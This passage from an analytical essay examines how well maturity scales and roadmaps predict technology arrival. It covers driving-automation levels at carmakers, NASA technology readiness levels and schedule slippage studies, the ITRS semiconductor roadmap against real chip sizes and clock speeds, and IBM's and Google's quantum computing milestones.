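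Private cars may yet follow the numbered sequence more closely, as their Level 2 systems are gaining functions every year. *BMWs Will Tackle City Streets Without Your Help Next Year* (Chilton, 2026) reports that BMW will extend its system to German city streets and country roads from 2027. *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026) reports that Mercedes plans to offer hands-free motorway driving at up to 130 km/h in Germany by the end of 2026, and MB.Drive Assist Pro in Germany and the US in the first half of 2027. Chinese customers already have MB.Drive Assist Pro, and WardsAuto reports that Mercedes intends to use it as the basis for Level 3 and Level 4 later.

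If that works, Mercedes will have gone from Level 2 to Level 3, back to Level 2 and up again. But WardsAuto also notes that the system lacks the full backup architecture of the higher levels. Adding functions at Level 2 doesn't provide the second set of brakes or the ability to stop safely without the driver, so it is weak evidence that Level 3 is getting closer.

In December 2025, China's industry ministry approved two Level 3 cars, a Changan for traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and an Arcfox for fast roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. The German systems struggled to find customers with about the same speed limits, and S&P Global reports that mainland China prohibits hands-free driving even at Level 3. The firm expects enhanced Level 2 systems to spread much faster than Level 3 until 2030, although it thinks cheaper sensors and better software will make later Level 3 cars more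 viable.

General Motors has the most ambitious plan, which is to let drivers take their eyes off the road, at first on highways, in the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and later in cheaper, higher-volume pickups and SUVs. When GM announced the system in October 2025, press reports said it would work on about 600,000 miles of mapped North American roads, but a person would still have to handle the exits. That is a far larger area than any robotaxi company serves.

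Sterling Anderson, GM's chief product officer, rejects reporters' description of the company's system as Level 3. *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026) quotes him as saying at a company event in October 2026, "We are not developing L3 autonomy." He argues that the numbering suggests a continuous spectrum and hides a gap between systems that need a human on standby and those that don't. GM wants to go straight to a car that can drive safely without continuous supervision.

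That description fits both Level 3 and Level 4, because neither requires continuous supervision. The car is Level 4 if it can always bring itself to safety when the driver ignores a request to take over, and GM will then have gone from Level 2 to Level 4 on highways. Otherwise the car is Level 3, whatever GM calls it, and the missing stage will have arrived about eight years after Waymo's driverless taxis. Tesla is also trying to go from Level 2 to Level 4, using the same hardware and AI in its customers' supervised cars as in its robotaxis.

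Hyundai is introducing a higher level of automation before a lower one. On 2 December 2026 Motional, its self-driving joint venture, began carrying paying passengers in Las Vegas with nobody at the wheel, in cars ordered through Uber. Hyundai's hands-free "Level 2++" cars, which use Nvidia's technology, are due in the second half of 2028, and a version with Hyundai's own AI should follow a year later. If those dates hold, its Level 4 taxis will have been running for at least a year and a half before private customers can buy the supervised Level 2++ system.

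Hyundai is behind its competitors in supervised driving, so its own choices explain some of that gap. But the two products also have less in common than their level numbers would lead you to expect. Jeon Byung-wook, who heads autonomous driving research at the Korea Automotive Technology Institute, told The Korea Daily that robotaxi software relies on a heavy set of sensors that private cars don't carry, and that the AI models for the two are "fundamentally not shareable". If he is right, Motional's progress in Las Vegas is little guide to when Hyundai's private cars will be ready. Hyundai hopes to develop its in-house system up to Level 4 eventually, which would give it a second route to a level it has already reached.

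## Do technology readiness levels predict development time?

A project that starts at a low technology readiness level (TRL) will probably run late, but its starting TRL is a poor predictor of when it will finish.

TRLs should be more useful for forecasting than SAE levels because they track a single technology through a series of tests. NASA also has records of many projects' starting levels and how long the projects then took, so researchers can compare the two.

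### Slippage in 28 NASA programmes

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, took three numbers from each of 28 NASA programmes: the TRL at the start, the planned duration and the actual duration. They calculated each programme's schedule slippage, averaged the programmes that had started at the same level, and fitted a curve to the averages:

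slippage = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL)

A result of 1 means a slippage of 100 percent. Each additional readiness level multiplies the expected slippage by e^(−0.56), or 0.57, a cut of 43 percent. A second curve of the same shape is fitted to the worst programme at each level. The last column below applies the observed averages to a programme with a five-year plan.

| TRL at start | Average slippage, observed | Average slippage, formula | Worst slippage, formula | Average actual length of a five-year plan |
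|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 88% | 209% | 8.9 years |
| 5 | 57% | 50% | 118% | 7.9 years |
| 6 | 20% | 29% | 67% | 6.0 years |
| 7 | 19% | 16% | 38% | 6.0 years |
| 8 | 7% | 9% | 21% | 5.4 years |

These percentages measure how far programmes missed their planned schedules, not how long development took. If managers had allowed enough extra time for immature technology, the average slippage would have been zero at every level. Some apparently did, since at least one programme at each level, including TRL 4, finished almost on schedule. That surprised Dubos and colleagues, who suspected that those programmes had started with a generous margin.

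The formula also can't be extended below TRL 4, because none of the 28 programmes started there. At TRL 1 it would give a slippage of 474 percent, turning a five-year plan into almost 29 years.

To help managers choose a margin, Dubos and colleagues drew schedule-risk curves. Each curve joins the margins that leave the same risk of an overrun at different starting levels. For a programme starting at TRL 6, the calculation goes as follows:

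1. The formula gives an average slippage of 29 percent.
2. The standard deviation, a measure of how far programmes typically lie from the average, is roughly a quarter of the distance between the best and worst cases. Here that is about 17 percentage points.
3. Slippage is assumed to follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve.
4. The bell curve then gives the margin for any chosen risk. A margin of 30 percent leaves a 50 percent risk of overrunning, 43 percent leaves a 20 percent risk, and 56 percent leaves a 5 percent risk.

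A manager who accepts a one-in-five risk of running late should allow a little over seven years for a five-year plan. At TRL 4, the same method gives a margin of 132 percent, for a total of 11.6 years.

A range of risks is more useful than a single date, but these margins are probably too small. Dubos and colleagues had too little data to establish the shape of the distribution, so they assumed a bell curve to illustrate the idea. In *Spacecraft Technology Portfolio*, Dubos and Saleh later modelled development times with a lognormal distribution, which allows for a long tail of very late projects.

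Dividing the range by four to estimate the standard deviation also suits larger samples than the study's, which averaged fewer than six programmes per level. Six random values from a normal distribution span only about 2.5 standard deviations on average. Dividing by 2.5 instead raises the margins at TRL 6 from 43 to about 50 percent for a one-in-five risk, and from 56 to about 70 percent for a one-in-twenty risk.

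### How much of the delay does the level explain?

Dubos and colleagues reported that their formula had an R² of 0.94, meaning that it accounted for 94 percent of the variation in the data it was fitted to. Those data were five averages, which are much easier to fit than the 28 individual programmes because averaging had already removed all the variation among programmes that started at the same level.

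Edmund Conrow re-examined the same 28 programmes in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (2011). When he repeated the 2007 calculations, he obtained adjusted R² values of 0.52 and 0.02, as reported in El-Khoury and Kenley's *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (2014). Adjusted R² deducts for the number of adjustable constants in a formula, because even a useless formula can fit a handful of points if it has enough constants. A value of 0.52 means the formula accounts for about half the variation after that deduction, and 0.02 means it accounts for almost none.

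El-Khoury and Kenley don't say which calculation produced which value, so neither value can simply replace the 0.94. They also report an ordinary R² of 0.26 from Conrow's own regression of schedule change, which used the data set the 28 programmes came from. This means the starting level accounts for about a quarter of the variation in schedule change.

A rough calculation from the 2007 figures, assuming each level had the same number of programmes, gives a similar answer. With the standard deviations behind the risk curves, a formula that reproduced all five averages perfectly would account for only 47 percent of the variation among individual programmes. That share falls to about 26 percent with the larger standard deviations suited to such small samples.

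The evidence that higher readiness levels go with smaller delays is stronger than the evidence for how much smaller. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) cites an analysis of 62 US defence programmes. Those that had reached TRL 7 by the start of system development finished practically on time and on budget, while the others were 20 months late on average and their development costs grew by 32 percent.

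In *System Maturity Estimation During Program Execution*, Kamp and Malalla also found a link between immaturity and delay in 151 observations of large US defence programmes from 2007 to 2017. Their evidence is less useful for forecasting because they estimated TRLs from testing records and used delay to predict them. They recommend treating schedule growth as a sign that a system is immature, which helps only once the programme is late.

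These comparisons can't show that immaturity alone causes the delays, because a programme that needs new technology is often more ambitious in other ways, with more parts to fit together and requirements more likely to change. Dubos and Saleh concluded that technological maturity could not by itself explain how much schedules slip.

### How long each step took

El-Khoury and Kenley studied actual durations, so the quality of the original plans doesn't affect their results. Their main data came from interviews in which NASA staff recalled how long 19 aeronautical technologies took to move from one TRL to the next. Twelve reached TRL 9, and the records for the other seven stop at TRL 6.

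Uncertainty about the remaining time fell sharply late in development. The standard deviation of the time needed to reach TRL 9 was more than ten years up to TRL 5, but 5.6 years from TRL 6. El-Khoury and Kenley took this as support for the US Government Accountability Office's advice to mature a technology before building a product around it.

But nearly all of that fall comes from one technology. The tiltrotor, used in the V-22 Osprey (an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane), took 22 years to go from TRL 5 to TRL 6. Without it, the durations in El-Khoury and Kenley's table give a standard deviation of 4.6 years from TRL 5 and 4.4 years from TRL 6. The other 11 technologies therefore offer little evidence that TRL 6 is a turning point. A forecaster still can't leave the tiltrotor out, because nobody knows in advance which project will get stuck.

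Even after reaching TRL 6, the 12 technologies that finished took another 1.3 to 19 years, with an average of 7.1. Surface Movement Advisor, a system for managing ground traffic at airports, took the least time, and the tiltrotor took the most. A forecast that added seven years to the date of TRL 6 would have been wrong by more than five years for five of the 12.

Up to TRL 5, a project's own history was, to some extent, a better guide than the average for all projects. Technologies that went quickly from TRL 2 to TRL 3 also tended to go quickly from TRL 3 to TRL 4, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). But early speed did little to predict the time taken by the steps after TRL 6. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest that this is because the technology passes from a research laboratory to a team building an operational system at about that point.

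The one strong correlation between early and late steps was negative, at −0.61. Technologies that took longer over the first step tended to take less time over the last. El-Khoury and Kenley don't discuss this correlation, and with only 12 completed technologies it may be due to chance.

El-Khoury and Kenley then tested whether past steps could improve a forecast. Some methods extended a technology's recent pace, others used statistical relationships between early and late steps, and one copied the most similar technology in the data. The benchmark gave every technology the same median duration for each step. The best method reduced the median forecasting error by only 15 percent, and every method did worse on the late steps. They warned that even this gain might be luck because the sample was so small, and advised using the plain medians until someone had tested the methods on more data.

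The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the sample contains only technologies that reached TRL 6 or TRL 9. It leaves out any projects that ran for years before being cancelled, and it can't be used to estimate how often projects stop. Some durations are also approximate, because the interviewers smoothed the figures when people couldn't remember exact dates.

Other data add only a little evidence. Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley (2012) found similar times between levels for nuclear technologies at the US Department of Energy, so the pattern may extend beyond aeronautics. But that data set was also small. An Army data set covers 582 technologies, but it records promised dates rather than actual ones.

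### An average can hide the slowest part

A spacecraft contains many technologies at different TRLs, so Dubos and colleagues gave each programme an average TRL, weighting each component by its share of the cost. They then rounded the average down, so 4.62 became 4.

Kenley and El-Khoury (2012), in *An Analysis of TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, object that such averaging treats an ordinal scale as if its levels were evenly spaced, with TRL 1 as far from TRL 4 as TRL 5 is from TRL 8.

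An average TRL can conceal the component that will delay the project. If a spacecraft spends 90 percent of its budget on equipment at TRL 7 and 10 percent on a sensor at TRL 2, its weighted average is 6.5, which rounds down to 6, and the formula predicts 29 percent slippage. A spacecraft with every component at TRL 6 gets the same forecast, even though the first spacecraft can't fly until somebody develops its sensor almost from scratch.

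Dubos and colleagues argued that components with a small share of the cost were either unimportant or already mature. Conrow objected that there is no particular reason to weight by cost. His argument is stronger, because a cheap part can delay the whole spacecraft.

The number of parts also matters. If each of ten instruments has a 90 percent chance of being ready on time, and their delays are independent, the chance that all ten are ready is only 35 percent. Dubos and Saleh accounted for this by giving each instrument its own TRL and simulating the whole spacecraft. In their simulations, delivery took longer when the instruments were less mature and when there were more of them.

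Some organisations rate a system by the lowest TRL among its components instead of the average. This "weakest link" rule relies only on the order of the levels and draws attention to the least mature part, but it can exaggerate how much work remains. An engineering manager at BP gave Olechowski and colleagues the example of a blowout preventer, the equipment that seals an oil well in an emergency. Its new valves, which nobody had tested under the sea, were at TRL 3. That put the whole device at TRL 3 and alarmed management, even though a test in a pressure chamber could quickly raise the valves to TRL 5.

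Conrow (2011), in *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients*, tried to make the arithmetic legitimate by replacing the level numbers. He asked experts to compare the maturity of all 36 pairs of levels and fitted a curve to their answers:

adjusted TRL = 0.346 + 0.012 × TRL³

TRL 6 scores 2.9 on this scale and TRL 9 scores about 9.1, so a technology at TRL 6 is about a third of the way to TRL 9. The last step is 31 times as large as the first.

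Those distances don't show how long each step takes. Among NASA's 19 technologies, the median time was one year for both the first step and the last. El-Khoury and Kenley also question what an expert means by calling one level 2.5 times as mature as another, since "maturity" might refer to cost, time, performance or a mixture of them. Jackson, Ho and colleagues (2015) observed in *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data* that the relative size of the steps varies between technologies. If so, a single conversion can't suit every project.

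A forecaster can avoid assuming how far apart readiness levels are by treating them as separate categories and estimating the delay for each one. This method requires data from enough past projects at every level.

### Measuring what is left to do

A technology readiness level (TRL) records which tests a technology has passed, but not how hard the next one will be. A technology at TRL 6 may still need years of expensive work, while another at TRL 2 may be easy to develop.

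Engineers have devised other scales to measure how difficult the remaining development will be. In 1998 John Mankins of NASA proposed the research and development degree of difficulty (R&D3), which has five levels. James Bilbro later introduced the advancement degree of difficulty (AD2). Both are meant to accompany a TRL. Two technologies at TRL 4 have reached the same stage, but if one has a high difficulty rating, a planner would know to allow more time for it or prepare an alternative.

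A difficulty rating is still a subjective judgement about future work. Klessova and Engell try to make this judgement more systematic in *Part 2* of a study of 38 development processes by scoring the effort a project still needs to climb the TRL scale.

Olechowski and colleagues found that few organisations had a settled way of doing this. They interviewed engineers and managers at NASA, Raytheon, BP, Bombardier, John Deere, Alstom and Google's hardware division, and identified 15 problems with using TRLs. Two of these directly concern forecasting, since a TRL doesn't show how much effort it will take to reach the next level or how likely the technology is to get there.

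NASA itself had no standard method for estimating the effort. On one project, BP had given each of more than 500 components a TRL and a difficulty rating of low, medium or high. Alstom used TRLs as one input to an estimate of a technology's chance of technical success, the only such estimate the interviewers found. People elsewhere mostly relied on instinct.

People can also disagree about a technology's level. An engineering manager at John Deere said that "the person who favors the technology will interpret the TRL higher". The person who knows a technology best often leads its development and may be competing for money or reluctant to admit a problem. Definitions also vary, even within one company. Alstom's divisions used at least three versions of the scale.

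A technology can move down the TRL scale without getting worse. Under NASA's guidance, a component that has flown successfully is at TRL 9 only for the same configuration and environment. If engineers put the identical unit into a different configuration, it can return to TRL 5. A forecast for "a TRL 9 component" should therefore specify the use, much as a forecast for a Level 4 car should specify its operational design domain.

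### Forecasting with ranges

More recent models use larger datasets and give probabilities instead of a single duration. Metcalf, Schendt and Vera built such a model for the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains and modernises American warheads (*Using Technology Readiness Levels to Predict the Future of Nuclear Weapons*, 2022). A typical modernisation involves 30 to 50 major components, and the agency tracks the TRL of each.

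They collected the histories of about 400 components and calculated the average and standard deviation of the time each step took. To estimate the time from TRL 4 to TRL 8, they added the averages for the four steps and took the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations. They used these distributions to simulate the progress of a whole warhead many times. The agency can't complete its first production unit until every component has reached TRL 8, but they counted 95 percent as enough in the model, assuming that managers would rescue or drop the most difficult parts.

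The slowest components determined the schedule. A programme might deliver 80 percent of its components on time and still be late because of the last 5 to 20 percent. The model predicted a longer engineering phase for one new warhead than the official plan did, partly because the warhead's components were less mature than those of earlier warheads at the same stage.

Outsiders can't check how accurate this forecast was, because the published version uses altered data and charts without a time scale. Metcalf and colleagues also acknowledge that their durations are biased towards short times, since components that have already reached TRL 7 or 8 are more likely to have been easy. The data may not yet include the components that made a programme late.

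Their method of combining steps may also understate the uncertainty. It adds squared standard deviations, which is correct only if the steps are uncorrelated. If components that are slow at one step tend to be slow at the next, as El-Khoury and Kenley found for the early levels, the total time varies more than this calculation gives.

The data also can't show whether technologies pass through every level in order. When a record jumped from TRL 4 to TRL 6, Metcalf and colleagues inserted TRL 5 halfway between the two dates. When paperwork put levels out of sequence, they rearranged the dates. Both repairs are reasonable for a schedule model, but they assume that technologies pass through every level in order.

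Manufacturing readiness levels, a companion scale for how ready a component is for production, worked less well. Some components had high ratings while factories were still struggling to make them. Production sites often based the ratings on the programme's milestones, whether or not anybody could produce the component, so those ratings couldn't help predict the schedule.

The largest data set comes from TechPort, NASA's public database of technology projects. In the *Journal of Cost Analysis and Parametrics* (2026), Kyle Coughlin describes a model that the Aerospace Corporation fitted to 10,490 completed projects. Unlike the study of 19 technologies, the model makes some allowance for failure. It multiplies every probability of success by 0.924 because another 854 projects had stalled or been cancelled.

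Under the model, a project that plans to go from TRL 2 to TRL 5 in two years has a 41 percent chance of doing so. It would need 8.5 years for a 90 percent chance.

The time a single step takes is just as uncertain. In the model, the median time from TRL 5 to TRL 6 is about eight and a half months, but 80 percent of completed projects should take between about two months and 2.7 years, a fifteenfold difference.

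These wide ranges seem well calibrated. Coughlin's team repeatedly fitted the model to four-fifths of the projects and tested it on the remaining fifth, and the share of projects that fell within each predicted range was within about 10 percentage points of the expected share. The test is weaker evidence for the final stages of development, because fewer than 1,000 of the projects involved TRLs 7, 8 or 9. Coughlin recommends the model mainly for projects that start below TRL 4 and end below TRL 6.

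Forecasters can therefore use TRLs to judge which of two projects is more likely to run late, and agencies use them this way when they require a minimum level before approving full development. With data from thousands of past projects, forecasters can also estimate odds, such as Coughlin's 41 percent, but they can't predict a date. A roadmap that puts TRL 5 two years after TRL 2 leaves out the 59 percent chance of missing that target, and forecasters can't tell from the level whether the delay will be a few months or, as with the tiltrotor, a couple of decades.

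## How closely did chip and quantum computing roadmaps match events?

The chip industry's 2001 roadmap came close in forecasting the size of a chip's smallest parts in 2016, but it overestimated how fast processors would run that year by a factor of about seven. IBM's quantum processors arrived on schedule until 2023, when the company changed the metric it was tracking.

Chip and quantum computing roadmaps gave numbers and years, so they are easier to score than a promise of "autonomous" cars. But the companies that set the dates were also working to meet them, which makes a success harder to interpret.

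### How the chip industry made its roadmap

American chip companies drew up their first shared 15-year roadmap in 1992, at a workshop chaired by Gordon Moore of Intel. Moore's law holds that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate, about every two years in its best-known form. Spencer and Seidel report in *International Technology Roadmaps* that the 1994 revision assumed this trend would continue for another 15 years. Many experts doubted it would, but the group couldn't agree on how to model a slowdown, so they kept the assumption.

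Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998. The result was the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which appeared in full every two years until 2015. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) lists 839 volunteers in twelve working groups. More than half came from chipmakers and about a fifth from their suppliers. They worked roughly as follows:

1. A central committee drafted headline targets for the next 15 years, including feature sizes, clock frequencies, voltages and costs.
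2. Each working group calculated what its own field, such as lithography (printing the circuit pattern onto silicon), would have to deliver and when.
3. The groups compared their tables and revised the ones that conflicted.
4. They coloured each target white if manufacturers already had a solution and were refining it, yellow if they knew of one, and red if nobody did.

Engineers called the red cells the "Red Brick Wall". A red number could mean that the industry would reach that number late or never. ITRS warned that it would be "a serious mistake" to treat every number as certain.

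The targets also leaned towards optimism by design. The committee wanted its headline numbers to counter the working groups' caution, and ITRS (2000) had adopted the most optimistic of three scenarios. Scoring the tables fairly therefore means treating them as ambitions as well as forecasts.

The roadmap had a more precise definition of arrival than most of the carmakers' forecasts. Under its definition, a technology was in production once one company was shipping 10,000 chips a month from production equipment and a second had followed within three months.

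### Chips shrank faster than planned

The main measure of size was the half-pitch, half the distance from one line to the next in a tightly packed row of wires. ITRS named each generation, or "node", after the half-pitch of DRAM, a computer's ordinary working memory. The table compares two ITRS editions with the dates Irei's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* gives for processors with the same node names.

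| Generation | 1994 roadmap | 2001 roadmap | Processors shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 2001 | Already reached | October 1999 |
| 130 nm | 2004 | 2001 | July 2001 |
| 90 nm (100 nm in 1994) | 2007 | 2004 | May 2004 |
| 65 nm (70 nm in 1994) | 2010 | 2007 | January 2006 |
| 45 nm | | 2010 | November 2008 |
| 32 nm | | 2013 | March 2010 |
| 22 nm | | 2016 | April 2012 |

Both editions put the chip generations in the right order, and the industry skipped none, but they assumed three years between generations and the industry took about two. The 1994 roadmap allowed ten years to reach 130 nm and chipmakers needed seven, a schedule slippage of minus 30 percent. The 2001 edition noted the two-year pace since 1995 but still predicted a return to three years.

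The 22 nm generation arrived four years early by these names, but the names had stopped matching the dimensions. The wires in Intel's "22 nm" processors of 2012 had a half-pitch of about 40 nm. The 2001 edition had forecast 22 nm for processors in 2016, but Intel's current chips that year, sold as "14 nm", had a half-pitch of 26 nm. Other manufacturers reached about 22 nm in 2017, so processors met the forecast about a year late. DRAM met its forecast on time, with the leading memory makers at roughly 18 to 20 nm by 2016.

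The names drifted because "feature size" gradually stopped being a fair summary of a whole process. In 2001, ITRS was already explaining that gate length, the distance current travels through a transistor, was shrinking faster than the half-pitch. Some companies were also selling "half nodes" between the official ones. Later, gate length nearly stopped shrinking. The 2001 edition forecast 9 nm for 2016, but Intel's gates were about 20 nm long. Manufacturers still multiplied the name by about 0.7 for each generation because improved designs continued to pack in more transistors. Today's "3 nm" chips have wires with a half-pitch of about 12 nm.

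Transistor density avoids the naming problem. The 2001 edition forecast that a high-performance processor in 2016 would hold 28.5 million transistors per square millimetre, 32 times as many as in 2001. Intel's large server chip of 2016 held about 16 million per square millimetre, and Nvidia's P100 graphics processor held about 25 million. At the roadmap's pace of one doubling every three years, Intel was about two and a half years behind and Nvidia about six months. Either is a good result for a forecast made 15 years ahead.

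Forecasts made closer to the date weren't always more accurate. Irei compares eight editions' targets for the area of a DRAM cell, which stores one bit. The 2013 edition gave that year's area as 0.0047 square micrometres. The 2001 edition had forecast 0.0041, which was 13 percent too small, while the 2011 edition had forecast 0.0031, which was 33 percent too small. The contributors had set a faster pace in 2009 and 2011, then had to slow it again in 2013. By 2017, the cell size that the 2001 edition had forecast for 2016 had moved to 2019, a delay equal to 20 percent of the original 15 years.

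New materials and transistor shapes generally came later than the 2001 edition suggested. It projected that chips might need a new insulating material, called high-κ, by around 2005, and that factories might adopt double-gate or fin-shaped transistors by about 2007. Intel introduced high-κ in late 2007 and fin-shaped transistors in 2012. Chipmakers had found other ways to improve the old designs, including straining the silicon so current flowed more easily.

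### Clock speeds stopped rising

A processor's clock frequency is the number of steps it takes each second, measured in gigahertz (GHz, billions per second). The next table compares the 2001 forecasts and those in ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) with the clock frequencies of Intel's leading desktop chips.

| Year | 2001 edition | 2007 edition | Intel desktop chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 GHz | | 2.0 GHz |
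| 2004 | 4.0 GHz | | 3.8 GHz |
| 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 4.7 GHz | 3.0 GHz |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 9.2 GHz | 4.2 GHz |

The clock-speed forecasts were good until 2004. The 1999 edition's figure of 2.1 GHz for 2001 was about right, according to Design & Reuse (2001). Then desktop frequencies fell and barely recovered. IBM did sell a 4.7 GHz server processor in 2007, matching the figure in that year's edition, but even its mainframe chips ran at only about 5 GHz in 2016. The 2001 edition had forecast 5.6 GHz for 2006, but desktop chips didn't pass that speed until 2022, and then only in short bursts. No chip on the market runs at close to 28.8 GHz.

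The 2007 revision was much more accurate than the original, but its forecast for 2016 was still more than double the actual value. The 2011 edition cut the expected growth again, from 8 percent a year to about 4 percent.

The cause was heat. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM had shown why smaller transistors could run faster without making a chip hotter. A circuit's switching power is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it moves per volt) times the square of the voltage times the frequency. The table shows the effect of shrinking every dimension by a factor of 1.4 and raising the frequency by the same factor.

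| | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per circuit | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Voltage squared | ÷ 2 | Unchanged |
| Frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power per circuit | ÷ 2 | Unchanged |
| Circuits per square millimetre | × 2 | × 2 |
| Heat per square millimetre | Unchanged | × 2 |

In the early 2000s, supply voltage stopped falling as transistors shrank. A transistor is a switch that leaks a little current when it is off. A lower supply voltage requires transistors that turn on more easily, and these leak far more. Manufacturing differences made the problem worse. Naffziger (2006) showed a set of chips whose top speeds differed by a factor of 1.25 while their leakage differed by a factor of more than three.

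The 2001 edition projected that the voltage of high-performance chips would fall from 1.1 volts in 2001 to 0.7 in 2007 and 0.4 in 2016. The 2007 edition listed 1.1 volts for 2007, so the voltage had not fallen in six years. With the same capacitance and frequency, a chip at 1.1 volts uses about two and a half times as much switching power as one at 0.7.

### Had the roadmap warned of it?

ITRS anticipated that power would constrain processors, though not in its clock forecast. A companion chapter, *System Drivers* (2001), calculated that processors built in the existing way would exceed the power limits of their packaging more than 20 times over by 2016. It predicted that designers would respond by putting several processor cores on each chip, which they did.

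The chapter also explained why frequency could not keep doubling with each generation. Transistors were getting about 1.4 times faster per generation, and designers had gained another factor of 1.4 by doing less work in each clock step, but that second gain was nearly used up. The contributors removed it from the forecast after the 90 nm generation. They still arrived at 28.8 GHz because they assumed that every later improvement in transistor speed would go into a faster clock.

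The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) kept forecasting rapid growth in clock frequency for too long. Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 in October 2004, yet the 2005 edition still projected that frequency would grow by 17 percent a year until 2022. ITRS didn't cut the rate until 2007, when it lowered it to 8 percent to keep a chip's power below about 200 watts.

*Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, an online review of the successive editions, defends the contributors in part by arguing that the numbers were targets, so missing them doesn't prove that anyone expected to hit them. That is fair for 2001, when the frequency forecast had a good record. It is weaker for the 2005 edition, because by then the largest processor company had publicly given up on the next step. Engineers had identified the obstacle years earlier, but the headline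 number didn't reflect it.

### Did the roadmap make itself come true?

A chipmaker can't move to a new generation until its suppliers have exposure machines, chemicals and design software that all work at the new size. ITRS scheduled early equipment for delivery about 24 months before volume production, and near-final equipment about 12 months before. If every supplier works towards the same year, the new generation may arrive that year because the roadmap named it.

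There is good evidence that companies used the roadmap to set their plans and targets. Spencer and Seidel report that many organisations based their development plans and investment priorities on the 1992 edition. ITRS observed that companies treated its headline numbers as targets to beat, which quickly made parts of the tables obsolete. This may be why the dates for feature size were too late, since companies could see from the published schedule how fast they had to move to get ahead of their rivals.

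The DRAM cell is the best single case. In 2001 nobody knew how to make the cell planned for 2013. Irei describes how researchers began looking for alternatives early, had a solution by 2007 and had overcome the limit by 2013, "barely in time". Irei credits the roadmap with identifying the limit soon enough to act on it. But the study is qualitative and doesn't include a comparable industry without a roadmap, so it can't show what would have happened without one.

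Chips had followed Moore's law for about 25 years before the 1992 workshop, which is evidence against the roadmap having had a strong effect. Extending that trend might have predicted progress as well as the roadmap did. The roadmap also had no budget and gave companies no orders.

Clock frequency is harder for the self-fulfilling view to explain. The same companies published the frequency targets in the same document and had strong commercial reasons to meet them, but missed them. The industry also missed its target for larger silicon wafers, for a different reason. The 2001 edition called for a move from 300 mm to 450 mm wafers in 2013. The move required coordination more than new physics, but it would have cost equipment makers a great deal, and by 2007 ITRS acknowledged that the industry was already several years behind. Leading factories still use 300 mm wafers.

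A shared date therefore seems to help companies get ready at the same time when a solution exists and enough of them expect to profit from it. The roadmap's hits are thus weak evidence of foresight, while its misses are more informative because they happened even though thousands of engineers were working to meet the dates.

### IBM's quantum machines

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1, and it can solve certain problems in far fewer steps than an ordinary computer. IBM published a roadmap in September 2020 that gave the number of qubits planned for each year's processor, and extended it in May 2022.

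| Processor | Planned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eagle | 127 qubits in 2021 | On time |
| Osprey | 433 qubits in 2022 | On time |
| Condor | 1,121 qubits in 2023 | On time |
| Flamingo | At least 1,386 qubits in 2024 | Smaller demonstration of two linked chips |
| Kookaburra | At least 4,158 qubits in 2025 | Not built in that form; name reused for a different design due in 2026 |

IBM hit three qubit-count targets in a row exactly, a better record than any carmaker's. However, IBM controlled the whole project, and a company can meet a qubit target by building a bigger chip, whether or not the chip can do more.

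More qubits may not make a quantum computer more capable, because its operations sometimes fail. If each operation has a 1 percent chance of failing, a calculation with 100 operations has a 37 percent chance of finishing without an error, and one with 1,000 operations has almost no chance. Adding qubits doesn't make each operation more reliable. When IBM unveiled Condor in December 2023, it also introduced Heron, which had only 133 qubits but made far fewer errors, and IBM built its later systems around Heron.

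In its new roadmap, IBM set targets for the number of operations, or "gates", instead of qubits. It promised circuits of 5,000 gates in 2024 and reported reaching that target in November of that year. For 2029, it promised Starling, a machine that could run 100 million gates on 200 logical qubits. A logical qubit is a group of physical qubits that work together so that the computer can detect and correct errors.

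Switching the measure from qubits to gates was an improvement, because gates are closer to what a user needs. But the switch also removed the 4,158-qubit target from the roadmap two years before it was due, so the current roadmap doesn't show that the target was missed.

### A milestone is not a useful calculation

Google's roadmap has six milestones, few of them dated, and the company counts two as complete. It met the first in 2019, when its 53-qubit processor took 200 seconds to finish a calculation that Google said would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. IBM replied that two and a half days would be enough, and other researchers later reproduced the task on ordinary computers much faster than Google had estimated. The calculation had no practical use. Google met the second milestone in 2023 by showing that a larger logical qubit made slightly fewer errors than a smaller one.

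Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, provided much stronger evidence of the same effect, with errors falling by half each time researchers enlarged the logical qubit. The third milestone is a logical qubit that fails about once in a million steps. Willow's logical qubit failed about once in 700 steps. Google's researchers estimated that reaching the milestone's error rate would take 1,457 physical qubits per logical qubit, while Willow has 105 in total.

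IBM met a similar objection in 2023, after it used Eagle to simulate a magnetic material and presented the result as evidence that quantum computers could be useful before they had error correction. Within weeks, other groups matched the calculation on conventional computers. Google's strongest answer came in October 2025, when it reported an algorithm that ran 13,000 times faster on Willow than on a supercomputer. Another quantum computer could check the algorithm's results. When Google applied it to real molecules, the problems were still small enough for conventional computers to handle.

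IBM set two goals for 2026. Its new Kookaburra chip is meant to combine error-corrected memory with processing. By the end of the year, IBM also aims to perform a calculation that the wider research community accepts as beyond any classical method.

Both companies' main promise is a large error-corrected computer in 2029. IBM's record so far is weak evidence of whether it will meet that date, because its roadmap goes from 15,000 gates in 2028 to 100 million in 2029, nearly 7,000 times as many. That increase depends on error correction working at a scale that neither company had demonstrated when it set the date.

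## Do levels make forecasts worse, or is technology hard to predict anyway?

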